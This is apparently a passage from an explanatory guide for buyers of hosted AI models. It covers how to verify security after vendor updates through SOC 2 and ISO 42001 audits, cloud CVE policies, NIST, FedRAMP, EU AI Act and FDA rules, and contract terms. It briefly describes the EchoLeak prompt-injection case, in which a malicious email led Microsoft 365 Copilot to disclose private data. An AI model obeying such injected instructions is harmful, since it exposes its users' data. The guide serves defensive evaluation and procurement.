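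Changes outside the weights get much less public testing. When Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5, it published a success rate for one technique, and Cloudflare tested the abilities of its compressed GLM 5.2. Neither company published attack success rates for the whole service before and after the change, though they may have measured them privately. A buyer can ask for these results, and a vendor that cannot produce them for a new filter or inference engine probably hasn't compared the service before and after the change.

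A vendor may change its serving stack many times a week, and a full evaluation takes outside testers weeks. Lighter tests are therefore reasonable if the vendor matches each test to the change. For example, after changing a cache setting, the vendor should check that customers' data stay separate, and after changing a system prompt, it should test again for prompt injection.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

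Vendors often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm writes it after examining the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year.

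One criterion requires the vendor to authorise, test, approve and document changes to its infrastructure and software. The auditor usually checks a sample of changes for evidence of these steps. This can reveal that a vendor's engineers bypass review, which customers could not learn by sending prompts to the model.

The criteria set no maximum attack success rate, and the auditor does not have to attack the model. A company could test a launch, approve it and document everything, yet still leak customers' data because its tests, like Cloudflare's, checked status codes and not the content of answers. The report also covers a past period, so the auditor has not examined updates released after that period, though they may go through the same controls.

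Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an AI-specific international standard from 2023, shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks. It has much the same limitation. The buyer should read the scope of either document first, because a vendor's certificate may cover its office systems or an older product but not the service the buyer uses.

### Public identifiers for flaws in cloud services

Most publicly known flaws in installed software have a CVE number, an identifier from an international catalogue that lets administrators check whether they have the patch. Vendors used to issue few CVE numbers for flaws on their own servers, since customers had nothing to install. In June 2024 Microsoft announced that it would publish them for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything. Google Cloud adopted a similar policy that November.

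These policies can cover hosted AI. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak, an attack on its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. A malicious email could make the assistant disclose private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers. Because the flaw is public, customers can add a variant of the attack to their regression tests and check whether the flaw returns after later updates.

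The commitments apply only to critical flaws, and the vendor usually decides which ones qualify. The CVE system also catalogues individual flaws, which makes it poorly suited to gradual changes in a model. If an update raises prompt-injection success from 1% to 3%, there may be no single defect to list and no fully repaired version. A buyer who finds no CVE entries for a hosted model therefore learns little about its security.

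### Rules that apply to updates

US federal agencies must apply security controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, and many private companies use it voluntarily. Its control on flaw remediation requires an organisation to test security updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them, and another control requires the organisation to analyse the security impact of a change in advance. In August 2025 NIST added a control on finding the root cause when an update fails. Only the vendor of a hosted model can do most of this work, because it installs the updates. The agency can test what it receives and ask for the vendor's records.

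FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, traditionally required vendors to get approval before making a significant change. In 2025 it introduced an alternative based on notification, under which routine changes need no notice. Vendors must report moderate, "adaptive" changes within ten business days after completing them, and announce "transformative" ones at least 30 business days ahead. One example of an adaptive change is adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services. An agency could therefore first hear of such an addition after it happened.

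The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attack, so an unplanned retraining that made an applicant-screening system easier to manipulate could count.

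The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Buyers need to check which date now applies to their use. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general models have had separate duties, which include adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents to the authorities. These duties do not entitle customers to the test results.

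The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for AI in medical devices come closest to what a cautious buyer wants. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application if they pass the tests. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022, and the agency published final guidance in December 2024.

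This method sets the acceptable result before anyone sees the data, like the non-inferiority margin in a buyer's regression test. A manufacturer whose device is built on someone else's hosted model would find the method hard to follow, unless the vendor kept the old version running until the manufacturer had finished testing the new one. The rules cover only medical devices, so the email company gets no such protection unless it writes something similar into its contract.

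### Contract terms and who obtains them

The table lists terms the email company could ask for, beside what vendors commonly offer.

| Term | What to ask for | Common offer |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Advance notice of changes to weights, filters, hidden instructions and sampling code | Notice before a model's retirement |
| Overlap | Both versions available until the buyer's tests are complete | Both available until the retirement date |
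| Test results | Attack success rates for both versions, with the same attacks, judge and filters | System cards for major models |
| Rollback | A return to the old weights and the old configuration around them | Old weights only, through pinning |
| Permission to test | Named accounts, permitted attacks, and a record of every blocked or rerouted request | General usage rules |

The vendor will want an exception for emergency patches, and the buyer should agree to one, because a 30-day notice period could leave a vulnerability unpatched for a month. For these patches, the contract can instead require notice on the day of the patch and test results a few days later. It should also set a deadline for telling customers about leaks, because Cloudflare took almost seven weeks to publish its account.

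A right to roll back may be the hardest of these to obtain, because many customers share the same servers and restoring an old filter may reopen a hole the vendor has just closed. A realistic alternative is the right to suspend the service without paying for it while the buyer investigates.

Evidence on who gets such terms comes mostly from ordinary cloud services. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012) is based on interviews with vendors, customers and their advisers. Vendors usually offered standard terms that favoured themselves, and those who won changes were mainly large customers, especially governments and banks. The vendor's right to change the service unilaterally was among the six terms that customers negotiated most. The study predates hosted language models, but the imbalance probably still exists. Signed contracts for AI services are mostly private, so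 outsiders cannot count how many include before-and-after security tests.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for financial companies since January 2025, requires a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical function to include rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect the service, cooperate in certain security tests and allow a transition period when the contract ends. A bank that uses a hosted model for such a function can insist on these terms, but the Act does not specifically require suppliers to report attack success rates for each new version.

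A small company will usually have to accept the standard contract, but it can choose between services whose terms differ, for example by buying the same model through a cloud provider that keeps old versions longer. It can also email the vendor to ask for permission to test, which takes the vendor little effort to grant.
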